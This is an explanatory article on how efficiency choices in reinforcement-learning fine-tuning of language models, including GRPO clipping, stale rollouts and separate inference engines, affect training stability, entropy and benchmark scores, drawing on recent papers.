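# How efficiency choices in reinforcement learning change what a language model learns

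## How RL fine-tuning works and where its cost lies

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to many problems, a checker scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it for mathematics, programming and work with software tools. It is slow and expensive because the model has to keep writing new answers as it changes. To save time, engineers reuse answers, cut long ones off, generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, or train on whichever answers are ready first. Some of these shortcuts change what the model learns. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter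 model began to deteriorate after 280 training steps when its answers came from vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, and its validation reward fell to 0.07. The same model kept improving, to a reward of 0.53, when its answers came from an engine whose arithmetic exactly matched the training software's.

Most published experiments of this kind train open models on math problems and record accuracy and stability. Few measure whether the model became less honest or learned to earn reward in ways its designers did not intend, so conclusions about safety usually rely on inference.

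### The training loop

RL researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. One training step runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, for instance mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The policy writes several complete responses to each prompt. Each response, with any tool use it contains, is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) gives 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, 512 rollouts in all, as a typical step.
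3. A reward function scores each rollout. For mathematics a short program compares the final answer with the correct one, and for code it runs tests. Where no program can judge the answer, a second model often supplies the score.
4. The training program turns each reward into an *advantage*: how much better or worse the rollout scored than a baseline.
5. An optimizer changes the weights so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The program copies the new weights to the software that generates rollouts, and the next step begins.

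In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model imitates demonstrations that developers collect once. An RL policy generates its own training data. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out that the policy has to keep generating new rollouts because it changes with every update. Changing how it generates them therefore also changes the training data.

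### From REINFORCE to GRPO

The simplest rule for the weight update is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives its gradient in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

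Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the policy earns. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of the small weight change that raises the quantity after it fastest. The prompt is $q$, the rollout is $o$, its length in tokens is $|o|$, its $t$-th token is $o_t$, and $o_{<t}$ is everything in the rollout before that token. The policy gives the token the probability $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$. $A$ is the advantage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts that the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself generates. For each token, the formula takes the weight change that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by the advantage, then adds up the results. If the advantage is negative, the token contributes a change that would make it less probable.

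Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so the probability-weighted average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero, and a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token adds nothing to the average. This holds only if the policy that generated the tokens is also the one whose gradient is taken. Training is called *on-policy* when it meets this condition and *off-policy* when the rollouts come from a different policy. Lambert observes that exact on-policy training is so slow in practice that recent language-model work tends to depart slightly from the theory.

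GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a widely used descendant of REINFORCE, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains an additional copy of the model to predict the baseline. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead, which saves the memory that the extra copy would occupy. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage is

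$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose four rollouts answer one problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2+3\times0.25^2)/4}\approx0.433$. The correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by 3 instead of 4, the figures are 1.5 and −0.5.) If two of the four were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The group would still take time to generate but would contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Every token in a rollout receives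 the same advantage, even the tokens in a mistaken line of a solution that ends correctly.

The full GRPO objective, which the optimizer tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\;\{o_i\}\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

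The new symbols are these:

- $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it wrote the group $\{o_i\}$.
- $\rho_{i,t}=\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$ is the *importance ratio*: the token's probability now, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.
- The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, commonly 0.8 and 1.2. Together with the minimum, it removes a token's contribution once the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction set by the sign of the advantage.
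- $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. Dividing by it gives a short rollout and a long one the same total weight.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave this term out.

When $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are equal, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* shows that each token's gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is then multiplied by $A_i+\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$. If $\beta$ is also zero, the update is REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline, except that it is also divided by length and by the spread of the rewards.

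The ratio starts to matter when the optimizer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generates 8,192 rollouts per batch (512 prompts, 16 rollouts each) and makes 16 updates from them. Only the first update uses rollouts from the current policy.

*DAPO* makes several changes to GRPO and reports the score after each. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems for secondary-school students. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Leaving unfinished, over-length rollouts out of the loss brought the score to 36%, and raising the upper clipping limit brought it to 38%. A gradual penalty for over-long answers gave 41%, and weighting every token equally, rather than every rollout, gave 42%. Replacing prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong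 gave the final 50%. Together, these changes to settings that many descriptions of RL would leave out added twenty points. *DAPO* added them cumulatively, in a single order, so the last change's gain of eight points might have been smaller or larger had it come first.

### Where the time goes

Generation takes the largest part of a training step. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO training of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 32 NVIDIA GPUs. An average step lasted 185.3 seconds. Generation took 133.6 seconds, the weight update 31.4, and recomputing token probabilities 17.9. Data handling and weight copying took the small remainder. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, and Gholipour and colleagues made comparable measurements on other workloads.

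| Measurement | Workload | Generation's share of step time |
|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already able to reason at length | 72% |
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B base model | 66% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | nearly 70% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 64% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | production-style requests | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | the same with long reasoning | 58% |

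Gholipour and colleagues list higher figures of 70%, 85% and over 90% from earlier reports. For the last figure, they rely partly on *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took it from another paper. Half to three quarters is a safer summary for models of this size, and the share grows as answers get longer.

Generating rollouts is slow mostly because a language model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token. The arithmetic takes much less time than the reading, so much of the GPU's computing capacity goes unused. Generating many rollouts at once helps, because each pass over the weights then produces a token for every rollout. The weight update does not have this problem, because the GPU can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. Hugging Face estimated generation times for 512 rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter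 model on a single H100 GPU, starting from a benchmark speed of about 1,200 tokens per second. Rollouts of 2,000 tokens would take about 14 minutes, and rollouts of 32,000 tokens about 3.7 hours. For a reasoning model of the same size, *SortedRL* (2026) cites 15 to 20 minutes as typical for one round of generation.

Rollouts also finish at very different times. In one batch that Kim and colleagues timed with Llama 3.1 8B, half of the rollouts finished within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 and 99% within 30. The last one took about 123 seconds, so at most 1% of the rollouts were still running for about three quarters of that time. The GPUs that had finished sat idle, while those still generating had to read all their weights from memory to produce only a few tokens at a time.

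Groups make the waiting worse, because a rollout's advantage can't be computed until every rollout in its group has a reward. Rollout times vary even more when models act as agents, calling tools and waiting for results over many turns. *Heddle* (2026) profiled a coding agent and found that the slowest rollout took over four times as long as the median. In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), one slow rollout delayed the seven finished rollouts in its group by a factor of 3.2. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) added up the GPU time lost on two tasks across several hardware set-ups. In the worst case, on a task of writing database queries, GPUs sat idle for 30% of their hours and lost another 9.8% to generation in small, inefficient batches.

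Some remedies don't change the training data. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them in a single pass, accepting or rejecting each by a rule that preserves the policy's own output probabilities. Iso and colleagues used this to speed up generation by factors of 1.5 and 1.8, and whole training steps by 1.35 and 1.41, with nearly the same accuracy curves as without the draft model. Jacob and colleagues noticed that in on-policy training, only the weight update has to wait for the last rollout. Their system lets idle GPUs compute gradients on finished groups while the slowest rollouts are still running, and updates the weights only once all the gradients are in. It ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the conventional arrangement.

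Other remedies change the training data. Engineers can put generation and training on separate GPUs and run both without pause, so that the model trains on rollouts from a slightly older policy. Hugging Face compared sixteen open-source libraries built around this idea. Zhou and colleagues start 512 rollouts, stop when 256 are complete, and resume the unfinished ones in the next step under the new weights. This raised generation throughput by up to 44%, and about 40% of the tokens in later steps were left over from interrupted rollouts. Engineers can also use low-precision arithmetic for generation, skip prompts that seem uninformative, set a token limit, or discard the rollouts that take longest to finish. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DORA* that discarding slow rollouts skews the group average towards short answers and throws away the long chains of reasoning that they consider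 most valuable for training.

Iso and colleagues describe the trade-off by expressing learning speed as effectiveness times throughput, where effectiveness is the amount of useful learning signal per unit of work. This is a good way to compare training costs, but it doesn't show what a model learns. Two systems could reach the same mathematics score at the same cost and produce models that differ in how long they reason, how varied their answers are, or how they behave on tasks the score does not cover.

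### What counts as an efficiency choice

An *efficiency choice* is a training decision that engineers make to improve throughput, memory use or hardware use. This definition is based on motive, so an efficiency choice may or may not affect what the model learns. Classifying these choices by mechanism would not settle the question either. Gholipour and colleagues separate "system" methods, which run the requested rollouts more efficiently, from "algorithmic" methods, which change which rollouts the trainer requests or uses. They class early stopping of rollouts as a system method, but acknowledge in the same passage that it can shift the learning signal.

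Seven choices are common in RL training of language models, and they fit the definition of an efficiency choice to different degrees. Separate engines for generation and training fit it fully, because nobody would want two programs to compute the same probabilities if one program did both jobs fast. Asynchronous generation, which lets the trainer use stale rollouts, fits equally well. Token limits come close, since they limit memory use and waiting time, although a developer may also want shorter answers for their own sake. Clipping fits only indirectly, because the efficiency gain comes from reusing a batch for several updates, and clipping is there to make that reuse safe.

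Choices about batch composition can reduce generation or add to it. Skipping a prompt before generation saves work, whereas *DAPO* generates extra rollouts to replace groups with zero advantage and learns faster as a result. Length normalization, which divides the loss by the number of tokens, is largely an implementation convention. Lambert notes that the factor $1/|o_i|$ comes from common practice and is absent from the formal derivation. Sampler settings are the least like efficiency choices, because engineers choose the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities during generation, mainly to control how varied the rollouts are.

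Each of the seven acts on an identifiable part of the GRPO objective.

| Choice | Part of the formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$ | which tokens still count after the first update on a batch |
| Separate engines | $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the source of the rollouts and in the denominator of $\rho_{i,t}$ | the generating software and the training software assign the same token different probabilities |
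| Stale data | $\pi_{\text{old}}$, in both places | the rollouts come from weights several updates old, or from more than one version |
| Batch composition | $q\sim D$ and the set $\{o_i\}$ | some prompts or rollouts never enter the sums |
| Length limits | the end point $\lvert o_i\rvert$ of the inner sum, and $R_i$ | rollouts stop unfinished, and someone has to decide what reward they get |
| Loss normalization | $1/\lvert o_i\rvert$ and the standard deviation in $A_i$ | how much each token and each prompt weighs |
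| Sampler settings | $\{o_i\}\sim\pi_{\text{old}}$ | the rollouts come from a reshaped version of the policy's probabilities |

Three of the rows concern $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which the formula treats as a single distribution. In practice, the inference engine samples the tokens using its own arithmetic, weights that may be several updates old, and the temperature the engineers set. The training software may compute the denominator of the ratio with different arithmetic, with newer weights, or without the temperature. The program will usually run despite these mismatches, and the loss may look normal.

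## Reusing each batch and clipping the updates

Generating rollouts takes up so much of a training step that engineers try to make several weight updates from each batch. In the run that Iso and colleagues timed, training on the same rollouts a second time would have taken roughly another 31 seconds, while a step with fresh rollouts took 185 seconds.

Many recipes instead generate one large batch of rollouts, divide it, and make one update from each part. This saves time because the GPUs wait for the slowest rollouts once per batch rather than once per update. *DAPO* makes 16 updates from each batch, with 512 rollouts per update, and uses every rollout once. By the 16th update, the weights have already changed 15 times since the policy generated the rollouts.

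### Correcting for an older policy

The REINFORCE gradient is an average over rollouts from the current policy, and after the first update the program no longer has any. It can still estimate that average from older rollouts if it weights them. For any quantity $f(a)$ that depends on the next token $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[f(a)]=\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,f(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho(a)\,f(a)]$$

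where $\rho(a)=\pi_\theta(a)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ is the importance ratio. Suppose the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the current one gives it 0.024. In 1,000 draws from the older policy the token turns up about 20 times, whereas the current policy would have produced it 24 times. Counting each appearance 1.2 times makes up the difference.

This correction is exact for a single token, but an exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, and the product quickly becomes useless. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and one such rollout would outweigh the rest of the batch. GRPO therefore weights each token only by its own ratio. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* that this generally biases the gradient,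 because the text before and after the token still comes from the older policy. The ratio itself can also be wrong if the inference engine and the training engine compute different probabilities from the same weights.

### The clipped objective

Even a correct ratio is only reliable while the two policies are close. PPO and GRPO therefore stop rewarding the optimizer for moving a token's probability too far on the strength of one batch. Leaving out averages and the KL penalty, each token contributes

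$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The optimizer follows the slope of this expression, which falls into three cases:

- If $A>0$ and $\rho>1+\varepsilon$, the expression equals the constant $(1+\varepsilon)A$. Its slope is zero, and the token drops out of the update.
- If $A<0$ and $\rho<1-\varepsilon$, the expression equals the constant $(1-\varepsilon)A$, and the token drops out as well.
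- Otherwise the gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the ordinary gradient with the importance correction.

Clipping does not weaken the update for a token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction from its advantage. If a token in a successful rollout has fallen to half its old probability, the update still pushes it back up. A probability can also move past the clipping limit. One large update can carry it well beyond, and because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can move it too.

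With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, the limits for a rare token and a likely one look like this.

| Probability when generated | Stops rising (ratio 1.2) | Stops falling (ratio 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | at 0.024 | at 0.016 |
| 0.85 | never: the limit would be 1.02 | at 0.68 |

The rare token loses its upward gradient after its probability rises by 0.004. The likely token's probability can rise by 0.15, to 1, without reaching its upper limit. Any token that starts above $1/1.2\approx0.833$ has an upper limit greater than 1, which it can't reach, though all tokens can reach their lower limit.

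### Training on random rewards

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of this asymmetry by assigning rewards with a coin flip. The advantage of every rollout is then zero on average, so the true gradient is zero too. If training still moves the model in a consistent direction, the algorithm must be the cause.

Clipping can produce such a movement. Once a token's ratio rises above 1.2, a positive advantage contributes nothing to the update, while a negative one still pushes the token's probability down. Bai and colleagues work out a simple case where the advantage is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal chance. The average push is then $-\sigma/2$ with clipping and zero without it. Below a ratio of 0.8, the signs reverse and the average push is upward. For most tokens, both effects can occur, and they pull the probability back towards its old value. But a token whose probability started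 above 0.833 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, so only the upward push can apply to it.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. True rewards raised the model's accuracy by 29.1 points from a starting score of 49.4%, coin-flip rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewards for matching a wrong solution raised it by 24.1. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. The Qwen model's gains were also smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data was collected, where rewards other than the true ones changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

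Much of the gain on MATH-500 seems to come from something the model already did. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and only predicted the program's output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer by announcing a Python solution, its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 37% to 15%.

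Shao and colleagues then removed clipping in three ways. In one version they deleted it from the loss, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch gave only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1. With clipping, training on random rewards made the model write code more often and raised its accuracy by about 21 points. Without clipping, none of the three versions improved reliably over 650 steps, although single runs rose or fell depending on the random seed. In June 2025 it was still a hypothesis that clipping bias caused the gains, but the abstract they revised in February 2026 gives it as the explanation.

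Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They copied the settings, ran several trials with and without clipping, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and about 0.1% on average. They calculate from these settings that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and conclude that clipping supplies no useful learning signal.

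However, that calculation compares only sizes. Under random rewards, the larger part has no consistent direction from batch to batch. A much smaller push that always has the same sign could still add up over hundreds of steps. The conflicting training runs are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the factor of 17.

Chen and colleagues also saw random rewards help outside the Qwen-Math family, in QwQ-32B and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose. If $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones an expected

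$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

of the credit that true rewards would have given them. With 16 rollouts this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the argument applies only to models that usually get the answer right. The formula also equals the *whole* credit that true rewards would give. On average, then, random rewards don't favour correct rollouts at all. This can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less during such training, but something else has to explain why it goes up.

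Memorization is another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and often answered correctly despite seeing only part of the question. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, its completion rate was zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On these, true rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Memorization does not easily explain the gains in other model families, although Chen and colleagues describe both the Llama base model behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

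In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues questioned whether random rewards reliably improve a model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient more closely, changed its performance little. They also tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good options and no language model. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. Because GRPO differs from REINFORCE in both reward normalization and clipping, the toy problem does not show which one caused the drift. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the starting scores in such studies, and argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt.

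*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review published in October, describes whether clipping raises accuracy under random rewards as an open question, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Results also change from seed to seed, so a handful of runs per setting can't settle it. There is better evidence that clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. When a model's most likely method is also its best, as with Qwen's habit of using Python, a push towards likely tokens will look like learning.

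### Clipping and entropy

The effect of clipping on entropy is easier to measure than its effect on accuracy. At one position in a text, the policy's entropy is

$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. *Entropy collapse* is the tendency of RL training to drive entropy towards zero, so that the policy writes nearly the same response every time. In most groups, all the responses then earn the same reward, which leaves the model little to learn from. Sampling temperature also affects entropy during training.

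In the runs by Chen and colleagues, random rewards lowered entropy steadily with clipping and raised it without. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by treating the two limits separately. They write $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ for the distance from 1 to the lower limit, which applies to tokens with negative advantages, and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ for the distance to the upper limit, which applies to tokens with positive ones. For random rewards and a simplified form of the update, the change in entropy after one small step is approximately

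$$\Delta H\approx c\,\Big[\,p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi_\theta\mid X]-H\big)-q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi_\theta\mid Y]-H\big)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of tokens whose ratio has fallen below the lower limit, and $p$ is their total probability. $Y$ and $q$ are the corresponding set and total probability for tokens above the upper limit, and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and the size of the advantages. The quantity $-\log\pi_\theta$ is large for rare tokens, and $H$ is its average over all tokens. If the tokens past the limits are rarer than average, both round brackets are positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

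The lower limit keeps the distribution broad by stopping the update from further reducing the probability of rare tokens that have already become rarer. The upper limit stops rare tokens from becoming common, which keeps the distribution narrow.

All this depends on the clipped tokens being rare, which is not true of every distribution. The proof by Park and colleagues covers positions where a single token holds nearly all the probability. For $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$, part of their condition is that this token has a probability of at least $1/1.2\approx0.833$, above which a token can't reach the upper limit. Another part is much stricter and depends on the vocabulary size. With 150,000 tokens and a small learning rate, it requires a probability of about 0.987.

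Language models often meet even this condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but it leaves out many where more than one token is plausible. When Park and colleagues trained a model with freshly initialized weights, whose token probabilities were close to uniform, clipping had no such effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

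The proof also assumes that every probability can change independently, which is false for a neural network, so the researchers tested the result on Qwen2.5-3B. After one ordinary update with true rewards, they copied the complete state of the training program and made the second update four times, changing only which limits were active. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015. These changes are tiny, but each comes from a single update, and a training run makes hundreds. In longer runs with random rewards and both limits set at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

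True rewards reduce entropy by themselves, because they teach the model to abandon lines of reasoning that fail. With the upper clipping limit removed, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true ones, although more slowly than with the limit. Clipping is therefore one of several causes of entropy collapse, but unlike the reward, engineers can change it without giving up what they want the model to learn.

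To see how this affects problem-solving, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each of three settings and tested it on four sets of math problems. They measured the average accuracy of single attempts and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Setting | Single attempts | At least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
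| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Without the upper limit, the model solved a wider range of problems, but a typical attempt was no better. The usual limit had reduced the variety of the model's attempts, which an accuracy score would not have shown. Across 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, entropy likewise correlated with success within 32 attempts but had no clear relation to single-attempt accuracy. This is probably the most useful result in the clipping literature for anyone concerned with how a model behaves as well as how it scores, since two models with equal scores can differ in how many approaches they still try.

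Removing the upper limit makes training less reliable. On MATH-500, results without it had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three runs, compared with 1 point for the usual setting. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B with no clipping at all. Over the first 100 steps, its accuracy climbed 11 points to 76.6%. About 50 steps later, the gradients grew out of control and performance dropped sharply.

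Higher entropy is not a goal in itself either. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems with random rewards, clipping concentrated the model on a few answers without improving its accuracy, presumably because the answers it was most likely to give were wrong.

### Rare words and other ways to limit an update

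Clipping affects few tokens, but those tokens may be unusually important. When MiniMax (2025) trained its reasoning model MiniMax-M1 with GRPO, the model did not develop the long chains of reasoning the company wanted. MiniMax used controlled comparisons to trace the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark the point where a model stops and reconsiders. The base model rarely used these words, so one successful update was enough to raise their ratios past the upper limit. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, and these words no longer contributed to the updates after the first round.

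Like the token at 0.02 in the example above, a word that appears in one place out of fifty can gain 0.004 in probability before clipping stops the rest of the batch from raising it further. It can gain again from the next batch, so clipping slows its growth without preventing it. But a slow-growing habit has to compete with faster-growing ones, and likely tokens face no such limit.

*DAPO* addresses this with an asymmetric range, keeping the lower limit at 0.8 and raising the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with probability 0.02 can then rise to 0.0256. The change added two points to DAPO's AIME 2024 score. It fits Park and colleagues' analysis, because it loosens the limit that reduces entropy and keeps the one that raises it. MiniMax found the asymmetric range less effective in its own training. Loosening the limits can also have drawbacks. When Bai and colleagues widened GRPO's range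 from 0.2 to 0.4 on each side, the gradient swung more and training accuracy dropped temporarily.

MiniMax's alternative, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), caps the importance ratio and keeps the token. Its objective is

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\text{sg}(\hat\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

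with

$$\hat\rho_{i,t}=\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that the program treats the ratio as a fixed number. The gradient then comes only from $\log\pi_\theta$, so the limit on the ratio never makes it zero. Suppose "Wait" appears in a successful rollout and its ratio has reached 1.5. With an upper limit of 1.2, the token contributes nothing under GRPO, while under CISPO it contributes its ordinary gradient multiplied by 1.2 instead of 1.5. MiniMax tuned only the upper limit and set no effective lower one.

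MiniMax compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B, using *DAPO*'s training problems. CISPO matched *DAPO*'s score on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. It also used *DAPO*'s token weighting, replacement of uninformative prompts and length penalty, so the two methods differed mainly in how they treated clipped tokens. MiniMax kept CISPO for its later M2 models, where the ratio may fall to zero but not rise above the cap (MiniMax, 2026).

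GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), from Alibaba's Qwen team, changes the ratio itself. It uses one ratio for the entire response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

If one token in a response of 1,000 becomes 1.5 times as likely and the rest are unchanged, $s_i$ is only 1.0004. The rule keeps or drops the whole response, so a change in one rare word isn't enough to exclude that word from the update. The limits also have to be far narrower than 0.2 to have any effect. The drawback is that every token gets the same correction, even if its own probability has changed a great deal. Bai and colleagues tried a similar sequence-level ratio in their own method and found that separate ratios for each token worked better. They didn't use GSPO's clipping, so this is evidence about the ratio more than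 about GSPO as its developers use it.

The same 2026 experiments show that GRPO gains stability by dropping tokens. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes and refreshed the weights that generated the rollouts only once every 64 updates, which made the data much staler than in MiniMax's comparison. CISPO's training accuracy collapsed at 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, while GRPO learned slowly but did not collapse. CISPO's advantage may therefore hold only while the rollouts are fairly fresh. A developer who switches to CISPO and later lets the data grow older to save time could lose stability, even if each change worked well when tested alone.

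Their own method, Proximal KL, replaces the cut-off with a gradual cost. Each token keeps its full importance ratio, and the program subtracts from its advantage

$$C_t=\beta\sum_{j=t}^{t+H-1}\text{clip}\big(\log r_j,\,-\varepsilon_F,\,\varepsilon_F\big)$$

$r_j$ is the probability of token $j$ under the current policy divided by its probability under a recent snapshot, and $H$ (here a whole number, not entropy) is how many tokens ahead the sum extends, stopping at the end of the response. If this token and the following ones are more likely under the current policy than under the snapshot, the penalty is positive and the token's advantage shrinks. With the recommended settings, $\beta=0.30$ and $\varepsilon_F=0.05$, no single token can add more than 0.015 to the penalty. A word such as "Wait" can keep becoming more likely, but training reinforces it less as the policy moves away from the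 snapshot.

On off-policy data, Proximal KL outperformed GRPO in all seven comparisons, by up to 2.58 percentage points over eight mathematics benchmarks. On-policy, the two performed about equally well. At 8 billion parameters, Proximal KL reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates, while GRPO needed about 640. The benchmark results cover only models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only the smaller model's scores include a spread over repeated runs. The pattern still makes sense, because a better way of limiting updates should matter most when the data are old and hardly at all on-policy, where every ratio is 1.

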